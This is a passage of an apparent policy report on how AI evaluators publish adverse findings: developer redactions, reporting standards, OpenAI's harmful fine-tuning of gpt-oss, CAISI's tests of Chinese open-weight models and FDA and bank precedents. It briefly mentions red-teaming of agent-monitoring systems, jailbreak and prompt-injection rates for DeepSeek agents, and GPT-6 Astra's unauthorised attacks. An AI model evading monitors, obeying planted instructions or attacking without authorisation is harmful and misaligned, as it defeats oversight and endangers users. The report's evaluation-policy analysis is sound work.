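OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. Wijk and colleagues had included more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The evaluators paraphrased others in curly brackets, so readers can tell which words came from an agent.

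OpenAI's influence went beyond redaction. The investigators disclose that they also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after its feedback, but readers can't tell how much the tone changed. The investigators took no payment but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits. They acknowledge that some of their editing decisions reflected a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident, but they stand by their conclusions.

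### Free conclusions and redacted evidence

By November 2026, METR had negotiated more freedom over its conclusions but could publish less of the evidence. It had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study assessed the company rather than a single model before release, but it raised the same problem of publishing sensitive findings.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, according to METR's redaction statement, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on them. Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so METR added a table describing which important evidence it could and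 couldn't discuss.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. Readers can't narrow this range without the missing evidence, and METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI blogger thezvi regretted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue.

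Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would expose commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the risks worse.

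Both reasons are plausible but hard to separate, because a method that helps a competitor build better models is a trade secret and may also be an information hazard. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in the decision, since it was preparing that month to sell shares to the public. A reviewer could help by stating which redactions it would have made for safety alone, as METR partly did when it assessed the labels on the Opus 4.6 redactions.

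| METR's work | Published | Developer's power | Effect METR reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sabotage review | October 2025 | Review before publication | No changes |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage review | March 2026 | Redaction and a general veto | One minor point reworded |
| Frontier risk pilot | May 2026 | Redaction, anonymity and silent withdrawal | Some supporting details removed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | Approval, and a right to block some conclusions | No changes to conclusions or tone |
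| Hugging Face inquiry | August 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Fewer direct quotations, some figures removed |
| Speed of Anthropic's research | November 2026 | Redaction, but not of overall conclusions on risk | Much of the key evidence removed |

The March veto was broader than the November redaction right, but far more evidence was withheld from the public in November. Contract terms only show what a developer could suppress, so readers also need the evaluator to report what the developer did suppress.

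### Reporting standards

A reporting standard can reduce arguments over each redaction by settling beforehand what a report should contain. In 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. It is voluntary and mainly concerns the benchmark results that developers include in their own model reports. It covers six subjects: why the test is relevant to a threat, how the test works, how the evaluators drew out the model's abilities, how the model performed, what they compared its performance with, and how they interpreted the result.

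A developer can provide nearly all of this without publishing a dangerous question or answer. For example, it can report that a test has 200 questions, that two virologists checked the marking and that the model beat most experts. STREAM also calls for an example question, and the developer could choose a harmless one of similar difficulty.

US AISI's biology result for o1 shows what such a standard adds. The institute published it in December 2024, before STREAM existed, and not as a developer's model report, so the gaps below do not violate the standard.

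| STREAM subject | What US AISI reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The test covers ordinary laboratory research skills | Partial: no score that would have caused alarm |
| Test design | Public multiple-choice questions in five sets | Good: outsiders can inspect the questions |
| Drawing out abilities | Results with software tools and with repeated trials | Partial: unclear how closely the tested version matched the released one |
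| Performance | Separate results for the question sets | Good |
| Comparison | Human experts | Good, though STREAM also asks for details about the people tested |
| Interpretation | Uncertain how the abilities translate into real-world risk | Weak: no result that would have changed this view |

The report is strongest on how the test worked and weakest on what the result means. US AISI could have filled the main gaps safely. For example, naming in advance a score that would lead it to recommend further tests wouldn't have helped anyone make a weapon.

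Readers can use STREAM to spot missing items in a report, but a developer could fill in every item and still describe its safeguards inaccurately or omit a test with worse results. Someone with access to the underlying evidence has to check for that, and readers need to know how independent that person is of the developer.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI systems, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluator's independence, access and transparency. METR's redaction statements are a practical example of transparency. In them, METR tells readers whether missing information affected the conclusions, even if it can't reveal that information. Such a statement depends on the evaluator's judgement, but it is much better than an unexplained gap and places almost no burden on the developer.

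### The pledges on embedded evaluators

Anthropic made a broader promise in September 2026, when it committed to have outside evaluators work inside the company. The commitment was part of chief executive Dario Amodei's call to slow the development of AI. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Both pledges are voluntary.

The pledges are clearer about access than about publication. In the post quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that reviewers with more access can form a clearer picture and are better able to draw attention to problems. He called METR's November assessment a good example of this, though separate from the new commitment. He did not say that embedded evaluators could publish without the company's approval, or how long the company could take to review their reports.

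Earlier work suggests that evaluators can have deep access and still publish. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and METR published an account in March 2026. In October it announced a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, and both companies let METR disclose publicly that the vulnerabilities existed.

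It would be harder if an embedded evaluator discovered, a week before release, that a hosted model can guide a beginner through an attack on a power company. Under terms like those of the Hugging Face inquiry, the developer could redact the whole finding, because everything about an unreleased model is non-public. Under terms like those of November, the evaluator could publish a general conclusion that the risk was high, but perhaps none of the evidence. The EU code's limit of 30 business days on delaying publication wouldn't help either, because it covers what outsiders find after release.

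The companies could address this case by promising to let an embedded evaluator publish a short verdict on release day, even if the developer disagrees with it, and the details after a repair or a fixed deadline. They could also let the evaluator announce when it starts work and whether the company has ended its access early. Customers would then know to ask why if a company dismissed an evaluator the week before a launch.

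## Published evaluations of open-weight models

Private evaluators usually need a developer's permission to test a model before release, and often to publish what they find. The developer loses this control when it releases an open-weight model, because anyone with enough computing power can then test the trained parameters, or weights, without signing a contract. There is then less reason to keep results secret, but the developer can no longer get a fix to everyone who has a copy.

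OpenAI published tests of its own gpt-oss models in August 2025. CAISI has evaluated several Chinese models without needing their developers' help, and a White House plan directs it to publish such evaluations. No law appears to have required any of these developers to take part.

### What changes once the weights are public

Keeping a model's capabilities secret achieves little once outsiders can measure them. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. Nine days later, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it on a par with leading American models in some cyber tests. CAISI published its own assessment on 17 July, according to NIST (2026). By then, attackers could already have used the firms' findings to judge whether GLM-5.2 was worth downloading.

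Some details are still worth withholding when a model's weights are public. An evaluator may have worked out how to retrain the model for harm, which would take outsiders months, and the dangerous answers in its transcripts are no less hazardous because the model is open. Withholding a new jailbreak matters less than it would for a hosted model, because a user with the weights can remove the refusals altogether.

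Publishing a model's weights also ends some trade-secret claims, including any claim to the weights, but the developer's training data and methods may remain secret. Graphistry suggested that Z.ai might have illegally "distilled" GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, meaning that it trained GLM-5.2 on their output. Outsiders could check GLM-5.2's scores within days, but the weights don't include a record of how Z.ai trained it. Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

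UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, points out that a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use and ban users. It can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. A private warning to the developer can therefore prevent harm only if it arrives before release. After that, those who would have to defend against the model's misuse need a warning most.

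### OpenAI's attack on its own model

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Its tests and disclosures were probably voluntary. The EU's duties for the most capable models had begun three days earlier, but OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million chip-hours. At typical efficiency, that is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. California's law had not yet taken effect.

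Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues retrained the model for harm, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Earlier developers had often estimated the danger of an open-weight model by how often it refused harmful requests, and the researchers point out that this misses what an attacker can do by retraining it.

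Wallace's team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, using specialist data and a web browser, and another on hacking puzzles. They wanted to know how close these versions came to "High" capability under OpenAI's safety framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The team mainly compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below High.

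| Area | Test | Result for gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Written questions about biological threats | Retrained version beat the expert baseline |
| Biology | Finding faults in laboratory procedures | Retrained version fell short of experts |
| Biology | Four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit | Retrained version about level with o3, and 3–5 points above DeepSeek's R1-0528 |
| Cyber | Professional-level hacking puzzles | Retrained version 3 points below o3 |
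| Cyber | Five simulated networks | Retrained version solved none without help |
| AI research | Software and research tasks | Ordinary version behind o3 and o4-mini |

Retraining made a large difference in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing. It made little difference in cyber, where the original model never refused and mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching copied software for flaws, but doing so against a live network would probably attract attention.

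OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI also argued that the release wouldn't significantly advance what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, because on most tests at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss. Wallace's team had not retrained those other models, so the comparison probably understated how dangerous they could become, which makes OpenAI's argument somewhat stronger.

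But the argument depends heavily on what other companies have already released. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing, and comparisons with them helped show that gpt-oss was no great advance. Any developer can make the same argument about a model slightly better than the last. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could eventually take open-weight models to High, so developers also need to consider the absolute risk.

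Readers can find differences between the paper and the model card. In the paper, the retrained model beats o3 by one point on a test of practical biological knowledge, while the card ranks o3 first. The paper implies that hints helped models with the simulated networks, but according to the card, no model solved one even with hints. The paper's results come from a near-final version of gpt-oss, and the paper warns that the two sets of numbers aren't exactly comparable, which may explain the first difference.

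### What the reviewers saw and what OpenAI withheld

METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang examined the retraining method as outside reviewers before release. OpenAI gave them a draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data and a one-hour session with its authors. METR (2025) also received transcripts from tests of a retrained o4-mini, an older hosted model. OpenAI limited METR's advice to changes it could make within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether to release the weights.

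OpenAI acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent. For instance, it added training data on finding faults in laboratory procedures, the skill in which the model was furthest from expert level. It also separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. If this advice had come after release, it could only have improved OpenAI's estimate of a risk it had already taken.

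In one urgent recommendation, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. The model card lists this among the recommendations that OpenAI adopted, but METR considers it only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but never said what they were or how it had chosen them. The public can therefore see the verdict and many scores, but not how much higher the scores would have had to be to stop the release.

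OpenAI had good reason to withhold the retrained models, which would have saved an attacker most of the work, and to describe the training only in general terms. Wallace's team judged that the benefits of transparency outweighed the risk from a description at that level. Withholding the thresholds is harder to justify, because nobody could learn to make a pathogen from a number on a troubleshooting test.

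METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, as it later did for its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. The review appeared 11 weeks after the release. OpenAI had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft paper and the final one, because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. METR says the removal didn't change its conclusions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defends using reviewers rather than fully independent tests because few outside organisations could run such large retraining experiments. It also reproduces contract terms that keep results confidential until OpenAI releases the model version tested. The results for the retrained versions of gpt-oss, which matter most for safety, could therefore stay confidential after the launch, because OpenAI never released those versions.

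### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI published the first of these evaluations in September 2025. None was a pre-release evaluation, although CAISI published the last one before the developer's planned release of the weights.

| Model | Released | Evaluation published | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | From January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Behind American models, and much easier to jailbreak |
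| Kimi K2 Thinking, by Moonshot AI | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than V3.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | About eight months behind the best American models |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
| Kimi K3, by Moonshot AI | Hosted from 16 July 2026, weights planned by 27 July | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Better than GLM-5.2 at cyberattacks, but well behind the leading models |

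For the 2025 report, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528, the most secure of the three, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Software agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. A company deciding whether to let a DeepSeek agent read its email could use these findings immediately, though R1 had already been available for eight months when the report was published.

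CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was eight months behind the trend for American models. It assumed that a model of ability θ would solve a task of difficulty δ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))). It then chose the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results and compared V4 Pro's ability with that trend. On CAISI's published scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That gap multiplies the odds of success by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro had a 50% chance of solving.

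DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only about two months. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included some that weren't public. On a private software test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a well-known set of science questions, they scored 90% and 96%. DeepSeek may have chosen benchmarks on which its model did well, or V4 Pro may have learned from public questions during training. CAISI could expose the difference only because it published the scores and kept the test tasks secret.

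For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on the agency's own servers. Staff reproduced two of Z.ai's reported scores to check that they had set it up properly. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that involved writing working attacks on software. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models.

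In 2024, UK AISI published nothing about biology for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1. CAISI showed with GLM-5.2 that an institute can publish a biology result for a named model and keep the questions private. However, CAISI measured how fully the model answered, not whether the answers were correct, so a confident but useless reply would count against the model as much as an accurate one.

The safeguard scores also understate what a determined attacker could do. CAISI used only prompts to try to get past the model's refusals, and did not test versions with the refusals removed. It did not test the service that Z.ai runs for its customers, which might have extra filters.

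Kimi K3 was the one case in which publication could have influenced the release of the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after Moonshot launched the hosted model and four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. It completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, described earlier for Claude Mythos Preview, once in ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 did not take full control of the target in any of 41 software tasks, while the leading models did so in an average of 20.

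Four days would have been enough for Moonshot to postpone releasing the weights, but probably not to retrain the model and test it again. The institutes don't mention warning Moonshot privately, and they had no power to stop the release. The way Moonshot hosted the model also limited their tests, so their estimate of its overall cyber ability depended on a single benchmark.

As far as the reports show, the Chinese developers contributed to these evaluations only through their published claims, which CAISI quoted or tried to reproduce. Unlike the American companies that worked with METR, they had no contractual right to redact the findings or delay publication. But CAISI also had nobody to explain odd results. Its GLM-5.2 report lists a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing software attacks, while the K3 assessment lists 24% for the same model without explaining the change.

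### How long before open weights catch up?

Published results can also show how far open-weight models lag behind hosted ones. In its July 2026 post, UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best hosted models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

UK AISI based the estimate on 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, and on longer attacks on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier and V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier. On the simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months before it. V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at cyberattacks when it came out. V4 Pro's gap on that test was therefore more than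 seven months, outside the headline range. UK AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of them.

CAISI's estimate of eight months for V4 Pro is compatible with UK AISI's estimate of five months, because CAISI combined five subjects, including mathematics and science, while UK AISI tested only cyber capabilities.

Defenders can use the gap between hosted and open-weight models to plan. If a hosted model shows a new ability in April, open-weight models might have it between August and November, without the hosted model's safeguards or monitoring. Kimi K3 completed the corporate network attack in July, about three months after UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview had done so. But it succeeded less often than Mythos Preview, and on average got only one step further than Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. UK AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate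 whether open-weight models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview made.

A gap of several months between hosted and open-weight models still gives defenders time to repair their networks. They need to know about the hosted model's abilities early in that period, which is an argument for publishing evaluation results promptly. Uren (2026) sensibly advises organisations to prepare, but argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models have closed the gap. Some people conclude that restricting dangerous cyber models has become pointless.

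### Do governments publish only their rivals' failures?

The White House's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, introduced CAISI's DeepSeek results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's website lists representing American interests abroad and ensuring American dominance of international standards among its duties. An agency with those aims has a motive to publicise Chinese companies' failures and withhold American companies' failures.

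Events in 2026 make the charge more serious. White House officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments, yet CAISI published reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. The order may have lapsed or had unannounced exceptions. But CAISI published nothing comparable that year about a new American model, although it had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

Another, more innocent explanation is that CAISI could download the Chinese models, whereas it tested unreleased American models under agreements that may restrict what it can publish. American models are usually hosted and the leading Chinese ones usually have open weights, so it's hard to separate the effect of nationality from that of access. CAISI's handling of a powerful new American open-weight model would be a clearer test. The existing evidence doesn't settle the question, because CAISI's report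 on Kimi K2 Thinking includes gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, only for comparison.

CAISI has published scores for American models, and some of them are alarming. In the GLM-5.2 report, Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on ExploitBench, well over twice GLM-5.2's score. A model that is better at attacks is also more dangerous if its safeguards fail, but CAISI presents this result as evidence of an American lead, while treating the same kind of result from a Chinese model as a risk.

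The comparison of safeguards may also favour American companies. CAISI tested their models with the filters that ordinary customers get, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters Z.ai adds to its own service. This is a fair way to test the danger from downloaded weights, but less fair for comparing the safety of Z.ai's hosted product with Anthropic's.

The findings may still be true. CAISI reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that no publicly available hijacking attack worked on GLM-5.2. Anyone with the weights can repeat many of its tests. The bias is more likely to be in which evaluations the government publishes and how officials describe them than in the measurements.

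The record is also better before 2026 and outside the United States. Both institutes published the failure of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards in 2024, and UK AISI reported GPT-6 Astra's unauthorised attacks in 2026. Both models' developers are American, so an adverse finding about Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would be a harder test of UK AISI's independence.

CAISI could answer the charge by applying one publication rule to every model, regardless of its country of origin. For example, it could publish a verdict within 30 days of each model's release, or say so if an agreement with the developer prevents this, so that readers can see which companies insisted on withholding the verdict.

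### One biology finding on two timelines

Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will guide a beginner through a dangerous step in producing a pathogen once someone gets past its refusals. The developer plans to release the model on day 15. The evaluator follows the practice of coordinated disclosure and normally gives developers 45 days to fix a problem before publishing. The table shows what a careful evaluator and a cooperative developer might do. The dates are invented, and all the disclosures are voluntary.

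| Day | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluator gives the developer the full transcripts | Evaluator does the same and asks the developer to hold back the weights |
| 2 | Evaluator gives the government's biosecurity agency the verdict and its severity | Same |
| 5 | Vetted biologists see the transcripts and confirm the danger | Same, and specialists in retraining learn of the finding so they can test how easily the refusals come off |
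| 15 | Developer launches with sensitive biology requests blocked, and tells customers why in general terms | Developer tells the public only that it has postponed the release |
| 35 | Developer and agency learn that a new, narrower filter passes its tests | Developer and agency learn that the ability survives an attempt to remove it |
| 46 | Evaluator tells the public that a biology safeguard failed and now works | Nobody new learns anything, because no user has the model |
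| 90 | No further disclosure needed | Developer launches a hosted version instead, and the evaluator publishes the verdict |

The 45-day deadline suits the hosted model because fixing the safeguard by then would still protect every user. If the developer misses it, the evaluator can announce that the safeguard still doesn't work, and customers or the agency can press for a repair. The evaluator wouldn't publish the transcripts or exact method in either case, because the possible harm is too great and some of the details might work on other models.

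The important deadline for the open-weight model is day 15, when the developer could release the weights. Because users can train the model to stop refusing, the developer has to remove the ability itself, which may not be possible in a few weeks. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its performance in biology. The evaluator therefore shouldn't promise to withhold its results for 45 days. It could instead tell the developer at the start that it will publish a short verdict on release day unless a new test shows that the danger has gone.

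If the developer releases the weights on day 15 anyway, people could make thousands of copies within minutes. That day, the evaluator should warn the biosecurity agency, allied governments, the websites that host the weights and the companies that sell synthetic DNA. The websites can stop offering the file and the DNA companies can check orders more carefully, but neither can change the copies people already have. On day 46 those copies would be as dangerous as on day 15, and publishing the method would help only attackers.

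The evaluator would then have to reconsider when to publish even the verdict. If the danger involved a pathogen, the evaluator might reasonably wait a few weeks while the DNA companies improved their checks. It couldn't count on having much longer, because outsiders tested GLM-5.2 within days and could find the same danger.

A developer can make this situation less likely by offering a hosted version first, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to release the weights within 11 days. A gap of two or three months would give outside evaluators time to find a flaw and the developer time to repair it or decide against releasing the weights.

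## Precedents: drug rejection letters, bank stress tests and the bird flu papers

Drug regulators, bank supervisors and virologists faced the choice between publishing and withholding an adverse finding long before AI evaluators did. The drug reviews and bank tests described here were compulsory, but the review of the bird flu papers produced advice that neither the scientists nor the journals had to follow.

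### Why drug rejection letters were secret

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. If the agency finishes its review and can't approve the application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter. The letter lists the deficiencies, such as doubts about safety, weak evidence that the drug works or problems at the factory, and may recommend ways to fix them. Many companies fix the problems and apply again.

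For decades the FDA kept its drug rejection letters confidential, at least until it approved the drug. According to *Transparency So Radical It Overlooks Law And Tradition* (2025), an analysis by Arnold & Porter, a law firm with drug-industry clients, FDA regulations bar the agency from revealing even that an application exists before it sends an approval letter. Companies say a rival could use a rejection letter to learn which trials the FDA would accept and avoid an expensive mistake.

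European practice casts doubt on the claim that this secrecy is essential. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) points out that the European Medicines Agency must publish its reasons for refusing a drug. Drug companies still apply there despite this requirement.

In 2010, an FDA task force proposed that the agency publish its drug rejection letters, but the agency didn't act on the proposal. Industry had objected that publication would be illegal. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* quotes Scott Gottlieb, a later FDA commissioner, as saying the problem "was never industry objections" but the number of staff the agency would need to redact the letters.

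### What companies disclosed when they could choose

While the letters were secret, the public depended on companies to describe their own rejections. In a 2015 study in the medical journal BMJ, Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues used their access to the letters to check how well this worked.

*Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015) gives the sample as 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, 48 about conventional drugs and 13 about biological products. According to *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015), the researchers broke each letter into statements that each identified one problem, then checked which statements matched the company's press release about the rejection.

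| What the FDA told the company | Number in the letters | Number the company disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons for rejection | 687 | 93 | 14% |
| Reasons concerning efficacy | 191 | 30 | 16% |
| Reasons concerning safety | 150 | 22 | 15% |
| Letters asking for a new safety or efficacy trial | 32 | 19 | 59% |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 | 14% |

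The 14% figure probably makes companies look worse than they were. Lurie and colleagues acknowledged that press releases are short and wouldn't normally cover everything in a letter. They also gave every statement the same weight, so a company that disclosed the one decisive problem and left out nine minor ones would score only 10%.

The omissions in the last two rows of the table are harder to excuse. A company can mention a new trial or a higher death rate in one sentence, and patients who took the drug in a trial would want to know about the deaths. Seven letters are too few to estimate how often companies conceal such findings, but the omissions matter even if they are rare.

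In 24 of the 61 cases, the company disclosed none of the FDA's reasons. Pink Sheet (2015), a trade publication, reproduces some of the study's figures by type of drug. Companies disclosed at least one reason for 17 of the 25 drugs the FDA later approved (68%) and 20 of the 36 it had not approved by the time of the study (56%). This fits the suspicion that companies say less when the problem is worse, but a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

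Companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, which the FDA sends when it considers an application too deficient to review. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters and found that companies had announced only 16 of them and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons, or 5%. FDA staff produced both studies, and the agency had an interest in showing that companies couldn't be trusted to describe its decisions. But the numbers come from comparing the letters with company press releases, and anyone can check the press releases.

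### Publication since 2025

In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 rejection letters and called this "radical transparency". All were for drugs it had since approved. *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) notes that most of the letters were already in the approval files on the agency's website.

On 4 September, without any new law requiring it, the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about drugs that were still under review or that companies had withdrawn, and promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. It would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details, but leave in the companies' names.

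The redactions caused problems almost immediately. Arnold & Porter's lawyers found them inconsistent and thought some letters still revealed confidential information. Capricor Therapeutics, whose letter was in the September batch, complained that the FDA had given it no notice and misinterpreted its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*.

In April 2026, an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing drug rejection letters. BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters* reports that the company called publication unlawful. If the FDA continued, the company wanted it to warn each drugmaker and allow ten days for objections. The European Commission must give an AI developer a similar period, one week, to object before it discloses disputed information.

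The FDA had considered letting companies check the redactions, but decided it didn't have enough staff. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said employees could also face criminal liability if they released confidential information by mistake. In BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty* (2026), she explains that the agency later solved its staffing problem by leaving companies out of the process. Excluding them left the policy more exposed to legal challenge.

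The FDA stopped publishing new rejection letters in April, confirmed the pause in July and resumed within days. By then it had proposed a rule to end the presumption that the existence of an application is confidential, and had asked Congress for explicit authority to publish. Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reported on 12 November that the releases appeared to have stopped again. The commissioner who introduced the policy had left in May. An agency can abandon a voluntary publication policy as easily as it adopted one, and CAISI likewise stopped publishing its research.

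The evidence of benefits is thin. An analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen called investors' response "unanimously positive", and analysts told BioSpace that companies now describe rejections differently. Repeating Lurie's study with letters from before and after September 2025 would provide much better evidence than these opinions.

### How far drug letters resemble AI evaluations

The trade-secret problem is much the same in both fields. An expert agency sees confidential data and reaches an adverse conclusion, which the company can then describe selectively, as OpenAI did in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The drug studies suggest that companies often do this when the agency's finding is not public.

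Gottlieb's complaint about staffing also applies to AI institutes, which are far smaller than the FDA. Redacting a long technical document takes skilled work, and missing a single sentence can reveal a secret. The FDA's letters were hard to publish partly because the agency wrote them for the companies. An evaluator could avoid most of the redaction work by writing a separate one-page verdict for the public from the start.

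The main difference between the two cases is that a rejected drug stays off the market, while AI developers often release a model after an adverse finding, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Keeping a rejection letter secret misleads investors and researchers, but few patients can take the drug in the meantime. AI customers can use the model, so they have a stronger claim to see the finding. A rejection letter also seldom contains anything useful to an attacker. The FDA's experience therefore provides good evidence about how to handle trade secrets, but almost none about how to handle dangerous information.

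### Public stress tests and secret bank ratings

Bank supervisors publish the results of stress tests but keep some other adverse findings secret. In a stress test, a supervisor estimates how much each bank would lose in a severe recession and whether it would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. In May 2009, during the financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve published these estimates for 19 large banks by name. It found that ten of them needed about $75 billion more capital in total. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act made regular tests of large banks compulsory and required the Federal Reserve to publish a summary of the results.

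Bank examiners also rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. The ratings are confidential, and a bank generally may not disclose its own. Supervisors fear that depositors would rush to withdraw their money from a bank if they learned it was rated 4, which could destroy a bank that might have recovered. They also expect managers to speak more openly to an examiner who won't repeat what they say.

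The 2009 results were safer to publish than a bad rating because the government had promised to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough privately, so the public learned of the problem and the remedy together. Coordinated disclosure is similar, but an evaluator usually waits until the developer has finished the repair, while the banks still had months after publication to raise the money.

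### When silence signals a bad result

When one bank publishes its results, it also puts pressure on the others to do the same. A standard argument in economics, which Sanford Grossman applied to product quality in 1981, is that companies with good results will disclose them voluntarily, until people can infer that a company that stays silent has bad ones.

Suppose five banks have taken a test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each bank knows its own score and can prove it. Investors know the five possible scores, and they value any bank that hasn't disclosed its score at the average of the undisclosed scores.

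| Round | Silent banks | Investors' estimate for a silent bank | Banks that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 90 and 70 |
| 2 | 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 3 | 30, 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | None |

By the end, four banks have published and everyone knows that the fifth scored 10, even though no law required disclosure. If this worked in practice, governments could let AI developers decide whether to publish their results, because customers would assume the worst of any developer that did not publish.

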